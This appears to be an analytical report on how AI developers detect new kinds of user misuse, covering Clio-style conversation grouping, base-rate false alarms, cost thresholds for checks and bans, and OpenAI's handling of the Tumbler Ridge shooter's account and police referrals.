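The research version has since moved further from what a misuse team needs. Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights and, in 2026, let teams at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each study about 250,000 conversations. Some results revealed violations of Anthropic's rules, and the company passes such findings to its safeguards staff. These studies are a useful extra source of leads because outsiders ask questions the misuse team would not. But nobody could read the underlying conversations, so errors were hard to catch. Some questions that had worked on a public dataset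 produced misleading groupings when applied to Claude conversations.

For the same project, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results. They identified nobody, but linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

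In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) doubt that the audit settled whether Clio protects privacy. They attacked their own copy of Clio and recovered the medical history in up to 65 per cent of the artificial chats they targeted, though fewer were vulnerable when the system processed more conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues want formal privacy guarantees, which the Urania system already offers. These guarantees limit how much any one person's conversations can affect the results, so they would also make a handful of fraudsters harder to detect.

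The conflict is sharper for business customers who do not let developers keep their data. In November 2026, Anthropic began a public beta that lets these customers hold the records themselves (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). In August, OpenAI was already testing an alternative to Anthropic's 30-day retention (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*).

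OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related exchanges. When the systems find a pattern, OpenAI's staff learn its category and severity but cannot read the content. Customers can investigate their own records and choose what to share. This is a reasonable compromise for known threats but much weaker for new ones, because every alert needs a category, and staff who cannot read the content have little chance of devising a new one. In severe cases OpenAI reserves the right to keep and review some customers' content after notifying them, but only content that its classifiers have flagged. Anthropic's arrangement has a similar weakness, because one customer's staff may not know that another customer has received the same odd flag.

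### Why small patterns disappear

Grouping finds common patterns, so it can miss a new kind of misuse while it is still rare. Even in safety work, coordinated activity below some threshold can pass without forming its own group in Clio. Anthropic keeps Clio's value of *k* secret because it would help people work out that threshold.

The payment fraud shows how this could happen. Suppose the developer handles 50 million conversations a week and runs Clio on a random 1 million of them, which it sorts into 10,000 groups averaging 100 conversations each. Each fraudulent account holds ten conversations a week, and Clio puts the sampled ones in a group with 96 genuine payment reminders.

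| Week | Fraudulent accounts | Their conversations in the sample | Size of the whole group | Growth in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 100 | 2% |
| 6 | 40 | 8 | 104 | 4% |
| 8 | 80 | 16 | 112 | 8% |
| 10 | 160 | 32 | 128 | 14% |
| 12 | 320 | 64 | 160 | 25% |

In week 4 the group's title would be something like "Write polite payment reminders", which would be accurate for 96 of the 100 conversations. Anthropic warns in its appendix that one group can combine several distinct activities in this way when the topic is small.

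### Ways round the problem

Tracking growth instead of size would help little. The fraud doubles every two weeks, but the table shows that the group containing it grows much more slowly. A group of 100 conversations would often change by ten or more from one sample to the next by chance alone. The growth begins to stand out only around week 12, and by then hundreds of harmless groups would have grown as much by luck.

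Processing every conversation would help more than a cleverer measure of growth. The group would then be 50 times larger and chance would matter much less, so the fraud's growth would be as clear in week 6, with 40 accounts, as it was in week 12 with the sample. At Clio's 2024 prices, this would cost about $24,000 a week. However, real business is less steady than this example, and payment reminders could rise by 4 per cent because it is the end of the month.

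Growth is also hard to measure if the groups keep changing. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so a group may seem to grow because the software drew its boundary differently. Anthropic advises researchers to measure how common something is with fixed categories and to use the groups only to understand what is in them. A misuse team could keep the central points of last month's groups, assign new conversations to them, and count the conversations that fit badly.

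Those badly fitting conversations are worth sampling separately. If a few people ask for something nobody has asked for before, their conversations may be far from every central point, and a reviewer could read a hundred such conversations in a day. Most strange requests are harmless, however, and misuse often resembles ordinary use. This method might find an unfamiliar kind of weapons research, but it would miss the payment fraud, which is hidden among ordinary office work.

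For fraud like that, grouping accounts makes more sense than grouping conversations. *TeleTwin* (2026) recounts how researchers who study influence campaigns moved years ago from judging single accounts to linking accounts that behaved alike, for example by posting the same links at nearly the same time. Twenty accounts that opened in one week and work the same hours could stand out even if their subject is common. Grouping accounts would also have suited Facebook's problem better than sorting posts by subject, because the Russian pages covered many subjects and took opposing sides. However, similar wording, one of the method's best clues, is becoming less useful as language models make it easy to word every message differently. Clio compares meanings, which helps with reworded messages, but a developer should compare the accounts' behaviour too.

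A team can also narrow the search so that a rare pattern makes up a larger share of the conversations searched. If only 50,000 of the 50 million conversations concern payment reminders, the 200 fraudulent ones in week 4 are enough to fill two average groups of 100. It is hard to know where to narrow the search, but one good choice is conversations that use a new capability, such as Claude's computer use in 2024. Few people use a new capability at first, so a small group of misusers is a larger share of the total, and the team's assumptions about what people can do with it are least reliable then. Criminals may need months to find a use for the capability, so the team should repeat the search after three and six months.

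Of these methods, linking accounts seems the most promising for misuse that looks ordinary, and searching around a new capability is the easiest to start. Developers have not published results showing which method finds new misuse earliest. They could find out with a small change to Clio's original accuracy test, which made every category large. Staff would hide an invented fraud in a copy of a week's conversations, first with 5 accounts, then 20, then 80. Analysts who did not know what the fraud was would then search for it with each method. The team would learn how many accounts a fraud has to involve before analysts notice it, and how many innocent groups they investigate first.

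## How many false alarms are worth accepting?

Any search for unknown misuse will lead investigators to check some innocent people. A developer can set its detection tools to miss less misuse, but its staff will then spend more time on false alarms. The right setting depends on how rare the misuse is, how much staff time a check takes and how much harm a successful check prevents.

### Why most flags are false

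Take the payment fraud that starts with 5 accounts and doubles every two weeks. Suppose the developer has 10 million accounts and a detector that flags 95 per cent of the fraudulent ones and only 0.1 per cent of the others, which is generous for a fraud nobody has seen before. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged account is fraudulent:

P(fraud | flag) = P(flag | fraud) × P(fraud) ÷ [P(flag | fraud) × P(fraud) + P(flag | no fraud) × P(no fraud)]

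The probability that a flagged account is fraudulent is the number of correct flags divided by the total number of flags. In week 12 the detector flags 304 of the 320 fraudulent accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so the probability is 304 ÷ 10,304, or about 3 per cent.

| Week | Fraudulent accounts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 19 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
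| 8 | 80 | 76 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 320 | 304 | 10,000 | 3% |
| 16 | 1,280 | 1,216 | 10,000 | 11% |
| 20 | 5,120 | 4,864 | 10,000 | 33% |

The number of false flags hardly changes because it depends on the millions of honest accounts. Detection is therefore hardest in week 4, when it would prevent the most harm.

Writers use "false alarm rate" for both the share of honest accounts that a detector flags and the share of its flags that are wrong, so this problem is easy to overlook. In week 4, 99.8 per cent of the detector's flags are wrong, even though it flags only 0.1 per cent of honest accounts.

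Making the detector more sensitive would barely help. Even if it caught every fraudulent account, it would find only one more in week 4. If it wrongly flagged a tenth as many honest accounts, the share of correct flags would rise to nearly 2 per cent. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about software that looks for hackers. He imagined a small computer network with two intrusions a day among 100,000 events. If a detector caught both but wrongly flagged one harmless event in a thousand, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. For two-thirds of them to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 100,000.

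### When a check is worth its cost

Weather forecasters use a rule to decide when to act on an uncertain warning. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of acting and *L* the loss that acting would avoid. The average loss from doing nothing is *p* × *L*, so acting is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, responding to the boy costs $60. If a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. So the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, even though as many as 90 per cent of his alarms could then be false.

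For the payment fraud, suppose that checking an account costs $20 and that finding a fraudulent one in week 12 avoids $1,000 of harm. The cost is 2 per cent of the harm avoided, so a flag is worth checking if it has more than a 2 per cent chance of being correct. The flags in week 12 are above this threshold, and checking them all costs about $206,000 and avoids $304,000 of harm. The flags in week 4 seem far from worth checking, since each has only a 0.2 per cent chance of being correct.

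But finding a fraudulent account in week 4 is worth much more than $1,000. If the fraud would otherwise run until week 20, stopping it in week 12 prevents 9,600 account-weeks of misuse, and stopping it in week 4 prevents 10,200. The week 4 benefit comes from only 19 correct flags, compared with 304 in week 12, so each correct flag is worth about 17 times as much, or $17,000. The bar falls to $20 ÷ $17,000, or about 0.12 per cent, and the week 4 flags just pass.

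This result depends on the fraud continuing to grow. If nine out of ten such patterns would die out by themselves, the average saving per correct flag is only about $1,700 and the bar rises to 1.2 per cent, well above the probability for the week 4 flags. The calculation also assumes reviewers recognise fraud whenever they see it. If they recognise only half of the fraudulent accounts they check, the bar doubles. A team should therefore use its own records to estimate how often small patterns grow.

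The rule minimises average losses, but a developer might care more about avoiding a catastrophe. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) simulated a month of daily warnings about a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. Average losses were lowest when the system gave warnings on 8 per cent of the safe days, but the risk of an unusually large total loss was lowest at 23 per cent. By this reasoning, a team looking for people who want help with weapons should tolerate more false alarms than the number that minimises average losses.

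### Checking groups instead of accounts

A team can discover the fraud without checking every flag. If reviewers check flags in random order in week 4, they will reach the first fraudulent account after about 500 checks on average. They may well mistake it for a debt collector, though, and they would need about 1,500 checks to see three fraudulent accounts and perhaps notice that they resemble each other.

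Linking the flagged accounts before checking them makes the search much cheaper. Suppose software groups flagged accounts that opened in the same week and work the same hours. It puts the 19 fraudulent accounts in one group and also forms 40 groups of honest accounts that match by coincidence. One group in 41, or 2.4 per cent, is then fraudulent. If a group takes ten times as long to check as a single account, checking all 41 costs $8,200, against about $200,000 for checking every flag. The expected benefit is $323,000, or about $32,000 if only one such fraud in ten would have grown, so the search is worthwhile either way.

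The number of honest groups is invented, and a real team might face many more. For example, a debt-collection firm whose staff all opened accounts on the same Monday would look very much like a fraud group. But even if only one fraud in ten would have grown, the search would be worthwhile with up to about 160 honest groups.

A team could also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, and proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals instead. In week 4, a flag from a second, equally good detector would raise the probability of fraud from 0.2 per cent to 64 per cent if the two detectors made their errors independently. In practice, both might wrongly flag the same debt collector. Waiting also lets losses grow quickly when the fraud doubles every fortnight.

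### Do people stop responding?

These calculations assume that a reviewer takes the ten-thousandth flag as seriously as the first. Repeated false alarms may instead lead reviewers to take later flags less seriously, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect, but the evidence for this is mixed.

False alarms fairly reliably reduce trust in warnings in the laboratory. In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told people to expect a painful electric shock, then cancelled it. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, each false alarm made the warnings less credible. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes an online experiment in which people could spend points on protection against extreme seasons. Over ten rounds, people whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less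 than those with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not they received a warning, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of safety. If a developer reacts to false alarms by flagging less, its managers may therefore stop trusting that unflagged activity is safe.

Most of the research outside the laboratory concerns tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 804 people, who were asked soon after 17 weather events what they had done. In counties where the share of false warnings was ten percentage points higher, the odds that people had taken any protective action were about 18 per cent lower. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons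 and Sutter, 2009) used casualty records and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take it. However, a cry-wolf effect would have been hard to detect because there were so few places where warnings were usually right. About 30 per cent of participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, and the average share of false alarms was close to 90 per cent.

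Trainor's survey also has weaknesses. Only 11 per cent of the people it tried to reach responded, and counties with many false alarms may differ from the rest in other ways. About 65 per cent of respondents thought false alarms were very rare in their area, although most areas had a false alarm ratio above 50 per cent. These beliefs did not predict what people did, so if false alarms change behaviour, it is apparently not because people keep track of how often they happen.

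None of these studies tested people who review flags for a living. Someone in a tornado zone may hear a few warnings a year, while a misuse team may receive thousands of flags a week. Axelsson found no experiments on computer security staff either, but he cites research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. A reviewer whose flags are wrong 97 per cent of the time is probably more likely to lose interest than the tornado surveys imply.

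Roulston and Smith calculated when forecasters should warn if people respond less to unreliable warnings. When protection costs 1 per cent of the possible loss, the usual rule is to warn once the probability reaches 1 per cent. If the public is slightly intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are fairly common, raising that threshold to about 30 per cent cuts average costs by more than half. But if people are very intolerant and confident forecasts are rare, changing the threshold saves less than 5 per cent. Roulston and Smith assumed a relationship between false alarms and people's responses rather than measuring it, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. New misuse resembles the case where confident forecasts are rare, so a developer would gain more from grouping accounts than from raising its warning threshold.

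Describing a flag honestly may also help. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, about 41 per cent described a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35 per cent described one issued without good cause. Telling reviewers why the detector flagged an account could lead more of them to take the first, more forgiving view. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also recommends transparency to reduce scepticism, and *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests presenting volcano alerts as signs of raised risk instead of yes-or-no predictions. A reviewer who sees "3 per cent chance of fraud" instead of "suspected fraud" will know to expect about 97 false alarms in every hundred such flags.

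### What false alarms cost honest users

So far the calculation has counted only the $20 that the company spends on a false alarm. It should also count the intrusion on the account's owner, an innocent person whose conversations someone has read. If the developer values that intrusion at $10, a check costs $30 and the bar in week 12 rises from 2 to 3 per cent. The flags, at 2.95 per cent, would then fall just short of it.

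Banning an honest user does far more harm than checking one, so a ban needs much stronger evidence. The rule changes slightly, because a ban does this harm only if the user is innocent. A ban is justified when *p* × (harm prevented) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (harm to an honest user). Suppose a fraudulent account would do $5,000 of damage, and a wrongly banned small business would lose $20,000. The probability of fraud has to exceed 20,000 ÷ 25,000, or 80 per cent, to justify a ban. If the developer automatically banned every account flagged in week 4, it would shut out 10,000 honest users to stop 19 fraudulent accounts.

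A developer can require less evidence for milder measures, such as asking a user to verify their identity. It can also let people appeal, but this undoes only some of the harm. Anthropic's count of 42,000 successful appeals in the first half of 2026 excludes anyone who was wrongly banned and did not appeal, and those who won still lost access while they waited.

False alarms may also harm the same honest people repeatedly. A detector that mistakes a debt collector for a fraudster this week will probably do so again next week. Reviewers should record why they cleared an account, so that colleagues don't have to repeat the whole review. The clearance should eventually expire, because a criminal could steal the account later.

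### Why good analysis is hard to grade

A team that accepts many false alarms has to show that its work is useful. Intelligence services have tried to measure usefulness for decades. Riehle (2025), who spent over 30 years as an American counterintelligence analyst, reviews three approaches in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*: checking whether analysts followed professional standards, whether they were right, and whether they influenced a decision. Riehle finds all three useful, but none sufficient.

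American agencies grade samples of their reports against a list of standards, such as explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. Two graders score each standard from 0 to 3 and then agree on a result. Accuracy is on the list, but graders usually skip it because it is hard to judge. Critics warn that tired graders may give credit for superficial features. A misuse team could meet similar standards with well-argued reports on frauds that everyone already knows about.

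Accuracy depends on what the analysts chose to write about, so it is a less objective test than it seems. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. It judged that 25 had proved correct, 8 had not yet proved incorrect and only 3 were wrong. But the committee had completely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, and a score based on those 36 assessments would not reveal either miss. The reviewers also admitted that some of the wording had been vague enough to allow a wide margin of error. The CIA also tried to calculate its "batting average" in the 1950s, but Abbot Smith, who worked on the attempt, concluded that it was impossible.

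Influence is the hardest of the three to measure. Riehle once wrote an analysis and saw a closely matching operation a few days later, but never learned whether the analysis had played any part. Influence can also be a poor guide to quality. In October 1990, American intelligence agencies correctly forecast that Yugoslavia would break up, with severe violence between communities, but the estimate had little effect on policy, partly because officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union. Conversely, a misuse team could persuade its managers to spend six months on a threat that does not exist.

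### Scoring a warning team

The US National Weather Service is a useful model for scoring a misuse team. It tracks how early its tornado warnings come, how many tornadoes it misses and how many warnings are false. It needs all three measures because improving one can make another worse. Lim and colleagues report that after 2012 the service put more emphasis on reducing false alarms. The share of false warnings fell, but so did the share of tornadoes it warned about and the average notice it gave.

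Detection lag is a misuse team's closest equivalent to length of notice. The team should record it in both weeks and accounts, because 12 weeks is much too long for a fraud that has reached 320 accounts but matters little for one that still has five. To reduce the distortion from undiscovered frauds, the team can group cases by when the misuse began and recalculate the lag for each period as it finds more cases.

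Outsiders will sometimes find misuse before the team does. For each of these misses, the team should establish when the first signs appeared in its own records and whether people failed to collect, understand, pass on or act on them. Tallying the answers would show which step to fix first.

Real misses are too rare, and discovered too slowly, for a team to learn from them alone, so it should also plant test cases. The team can use the test that hides an invented fraud in copied records to score its investigators as well as their search methods, if someone also records how long the investigators take and whether their report reaches a manager. The team needs quite a few tests to learn much. If it finds 8 of 10 planted cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 44 to 97 per cent. Finding 40 of 50 would narrow this to between 66 and 90 per cent. The tests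 will be too easy if the people who design them share the investigators' assumptions. Cases published by other companies would be one source of tests that the investigators don't expect.

Finally, the team should review cases in which nothing seems to have happened, such as those a reviewer closed as harmless. If a second reviewer re-examines 300 of these closed cases, chosen at random, and finds no misuse, the share of mistakes is probably below 1 per cent. But 1 per cent of 10,000 closed cases would still be 100 mistakes. Random checks of accounts that nobody flagged are much less useful. In week 12 the detector has missed only 16 fraudulent accounts among nearly 10 million, so a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none.

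The other kind is the warning that came to nothing. Martin Herem, then the new commander of Estonia's defence forces, reportedly told his intelligence chief in 2018, "Failure is written into your job description", partly because of the warning paradox. To avoid mistaking a successful warning for a false alarm, a developer can ask someone who does not know the outcome to judge whether the evidence justified the warning at the time. It should also compare the number of false alarms with the number it agreed to accept. If it runs a check whenever the chance of misuse is at least 2 per cent, as many as 49 in 50 checks may find nothing. A team whose checks nearly always find misuse has probably set its bar too high.

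## When does a warning lead to action?

A developer that has decided how many false alarms to accept may still not know what to do when a check finds something alarming but unclear. OpenAI faced this problem in June 2025, when it closed a ChatGPT user's account but did not tell the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

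According to a February 26 letter to the Canadian government from OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the user's account, and reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account for a violation but did not refer her because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for doing so.

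The public knows about the discussion inside the company through journalists. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter, the suspect had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated whether to act, and some thought her messages pointed to real violence. Management decided against alerting the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the same reporting.

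On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had been using a second account. Its system for catching banned users who return had missed it. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026).

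Survivors, victims' families and the province of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). The province also claims that one phone call could have prevented the attack. No court has tested either claim. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where many witnesses and records are.

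On December 3, 2026, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found no compelling reason for blanket secrecy, partly because the press had already described many of the conversations. Neither the police nor the province had asked her to seal them. She set the release for December 8 but held back the conversations about weapons and explosives. She gave the two sides 14 days to discuss a narrower proposal for sealing those.

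The logs may show how alarming the conversations looked in June 2025. But the user kept talking to ChatGPT after the ban, on an account the reviewers did not know about, so readers will need to separate what she wrote there from what the reviewers could see.

### A threshold that asked for too much

Detection worked the first time, since OpenAI's system flagged the account and people read the conversations. What failed next is still in dispute. If the province is right, the reviewers understood the danger and warned their leaders, who did not respond. If the staff instead disagreed about what the messages meant, part of the failure was in interpreting them.

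In either case, the threshold made a referral unlikely. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. This implies that reviewers had previously expected to find these details in the chats, though people planning an attack have little reason to tell a chatbot when it will happen.

Even the wording of the threshold varied. OpenAI's first public statement, as quoted by The Standard, referred to a "credible or imminent plan", while O'Leary's letter a few days later said "credible and imminent planning". A believable plan without a date is enough for a referral under the first wording but not under the second. A dozen people debating an urgent case need to know which rule they are applying.

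*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) criticises military planners for a similar mistake. They divide warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones, which falsely reassures policymakers that they will receive an unambiguous warning before they have to act. Copple uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war as examples of what can happen when no such warning comes.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats warning as an analyst's repeated choice between alerting a decision-maker now and waiting until more is known. Waiting can be sensible, but only if more evidence is likely to arrive. When OpenAI banned the account, it cut off its best source of evidence about the user, and it did not know about her second account. It had in effect decided that her messages justified a ban but not a warning to anyone who could check on her.

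OpenAI may also have missed a later opportunity. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. She said it had begun working on those criteria with outside experts "several months ago", but did not say when they took effect. If they were in use before February 10, applying them to accounts that OpenAI had already banned for violence might have identified this one in time. O'Leary mentions no such review. When a developer lowers its referral threshold, it should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

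OpenAI's failure was that it did not refer the case to the police. A referral would have given them a name and some violent writing eight months before the attack. They might have visited her home and asked about weapons, or concluded that they had no grounds to do anything. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

### Reporting more people to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Trained staff review what the automated systems flag. They can dismiss a case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The risk must still be imminent, but OpenAI no longer requires the user to have stated a target, means and timing.

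On October 30, 2026, OpenAI said in a post that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, a little more than two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not disclose which countries were involved or how many cases led to arrests. Without that information, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much difference the looser criteria made or how often the company was right.

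OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports in support. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. They held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If the dates are right, his detention began in June, so the referral was not one of the 200. The other report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

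The report in the Brazilian case may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail for nearly two months. The main objection to wider reporting is that it turns AI companies into surveillance bodies, and both possibilities bear on it. Many people tell a chatbot things they would not tell anyone else, including violent thoughts they will never act on. If they expect a company to read those thoughts and pass them to the police, some may stop looking for help.

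The scale of reporting makes this a practical concern. In the first half of 2026, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' conversations and 28 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. In the following three months, the company volunteered information about possible violence more times than it had received these requests in the previous six. In the first half of the year, it also sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation. That is about 300 times as many a month as its referrals over violence, but illegal images are much easier to recognise than dangerous intentions.

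A looser reporting threshold can catch more attackers, but it also reports more harmless people. Suppose a company's reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that describe violence, and ten of them belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule that requires a target, means and timing, the company reports two of the ten attackers and 50 harmless people. Under a looser rule, it reports six attackers and 1,000 harmless people. That is 950 more harmless people reported to find four more attackers, or about 240 for each one. Many people would accept that if each report led only to a short police visit, but far fewer would if it led to weeks in jail.

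The right threshold for a referral therefore depends partly on what the police do with it, which a developer cannot control and may not learn. The developer can at least send the whole conversation, including the model's replies, say how uncertain it is, and ask what happened afterwards.

In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante objects to companies setting the threshold at all. Banks must by law report suspected money laundering, and health professionals must report patients who pose a serious threat. AI companies have no comparable duty in Canada, so they decide for themselves and face no penalty for getting it wrong. This is a good argument for a public rule, but a law that punished companies for failing to report, and never for reporting needlessly, would encourage them to report every case they were unsure about. Requiring them to publish the number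 of referrals and their outcomes would carry less risk of that. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including those figures.

### What one person can teach about patterns

Tumbler Ridge is only a partial guide to new kinds of misuse. It involved one person, and OpenAI already monitored violent threats, so it offers little help in noticing a payment fraud that is spreading through 20 ordinary-looking accounts. Evidence about a single person may also never get any clearer, whereas a team that waits two weeks before acting on the fraud will have twice as many accounts to examine and a better idea of what they are for.

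It is also a case that people examined because it ended in a massacre. OpenAI has not published how many other accounts it banned in 2025 for similar conversations, or how many of those users went on to hurt someone. If there were thousands of these accounts and none of their users hurt anyone, the reviewers' decision was more understandable than it looks now.

The case applies to patterns only in what happened after detection. Staff had ambiguous evidence and two main options, but a rule allowed the second only with evidence they were unlikely to get. An investigator with 20 suspicious accounts could easily end up in the same position.

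### Preparing responses for ambiguous signs

Roberta Wohlstetter ended her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor by advising governments to plan in advance how to act on ambiguous signs of an attack, because she thought the signs would almost always be ambiguous. Some might prove false, so a government had to be able to respond to one false alarm after another without starting a war. In the foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling called Pearl Harbor a "supremely ordinary blunder" by a well-informed government (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). If such blunders are ordinary, planning for them is safer than hoping that staff will improvise well.

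For an AI developer, this means having several responses between doing nothing and closing an account. The table shows four possible responses to one account in the payment fraud example. The figures for a ban are the invented ones used earlier to weigh false alarms. The figures for the two restrictions are new and also invented.

| Response | Damage prevented if the account is fraudulent | Harm if the user is honest | Use it when the chance of fraud is above |
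|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | None directly | $30 in staff time and intrusion | 3% |
| Rate limit: a cap on messages per day | $2,000 | $500 | 20% |
| Feature restriction: no automated sending | $3,000 | $2,000 | 60% |
| Ban | $5,000 | $20,000 | 90% |

The threshold for watching is the same as the earlier one for a check in week 12. The others come from comparing each response with the milder one above it. For example, a feature restriction prevents $1,000 more damage than a rate limit, but costs an honest user $1,500 more. If *p* is the probability of fraud, the restriction is the better choice when *p* × 1,000 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 1,500, which is when *p* is above 60 per cent.

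If a ban were the only option, the team would have to be 80 per cent sure before doing anything to the account. With the milder responses, it can act against fraudsters earlier, when it is only 20 per cent sure. Because a feature restriction already prevents much of the damage, the threshold for a ban rises to 90 per cent, and the team bans fewer honest customers.

A mild response can also give the team more time. Suppose the team caps messages on the 20 accounts in week 4, and the fraud then doubles every four weeks instead of every two. By week 12 there will be 80 accounts instead of 320. But the fraudsters may notice the cap and change their methods, which they would not do if the team only watched. The cap should expire after, say, 30 days unless someone renews it, so that honest debt collectors aren't still restricted after the team has forgotten why.

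OpenAI's October post describes a similar series of steps for violence, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) lists. ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs. It will be able to end a conversation in which someone is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. The company bans users who break its rules on violence. It has not publicly defined the warning signs, so outsiders cannot judge whether each step comes at a sensible point.

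Referral is for harm that a person could do even after losing access to the model, so it should not be placed at the top of this series as a more severe ban. The Tumbler Ridge attacker did not need a ChatGPT account to carry out a shooting, so banning her did nothing about the greatest danger. In every serious case, reviewers should therefore decide separately whether the user should keep the account and whether someone outside the company needs to know.

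For the second question, a workable threshold might be that trained reviewers see a real possibility of serious violence and can point to something specific in the conversations, even if it doesn't include a date. There are also options short of calling the police. OpenAI already notifies parents in some cases, and Canadian officials have reportedly discussed having outside experts assess flagged conversations before anyone decides whether to refer them. For the payment fraud, the threshold could be evidence that identifies victims who have not yet paid, because their banks could still protect them.

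Prepared responses can fail without anyone noticing. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* described a test of the alerts that OpenAI promises to parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts about those conversations. Police referrals have a different purpose from these alerts but could fail in the same way, so the test cases that a developer plants should run through the whole process, up to the point where someone would make the referral.

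### When reviewers disagree

Even with thresholds, people will disagree about whether a case meets them. If the reports about Tumbler Ridge are correct, some employees saw the danger but had no way to escalate their concerns once management had decided. A developer can agree in advance on how to escalate such disagreements.

1. Each reviewer writes down a judgement and the main reason for it before hearing anyone else's.
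2. If even one reviewer wants stronger action, the case goes to a second panel, which includes someone from outside the enforcement team. The panel has a day to decide when lives may be at risk and a week for something like the payment fraud.
3. If the panel is divided, a named executive decides and records the reason.
4. The case reopens on a set date, and sooner if the user returns or the company changes the threshold.

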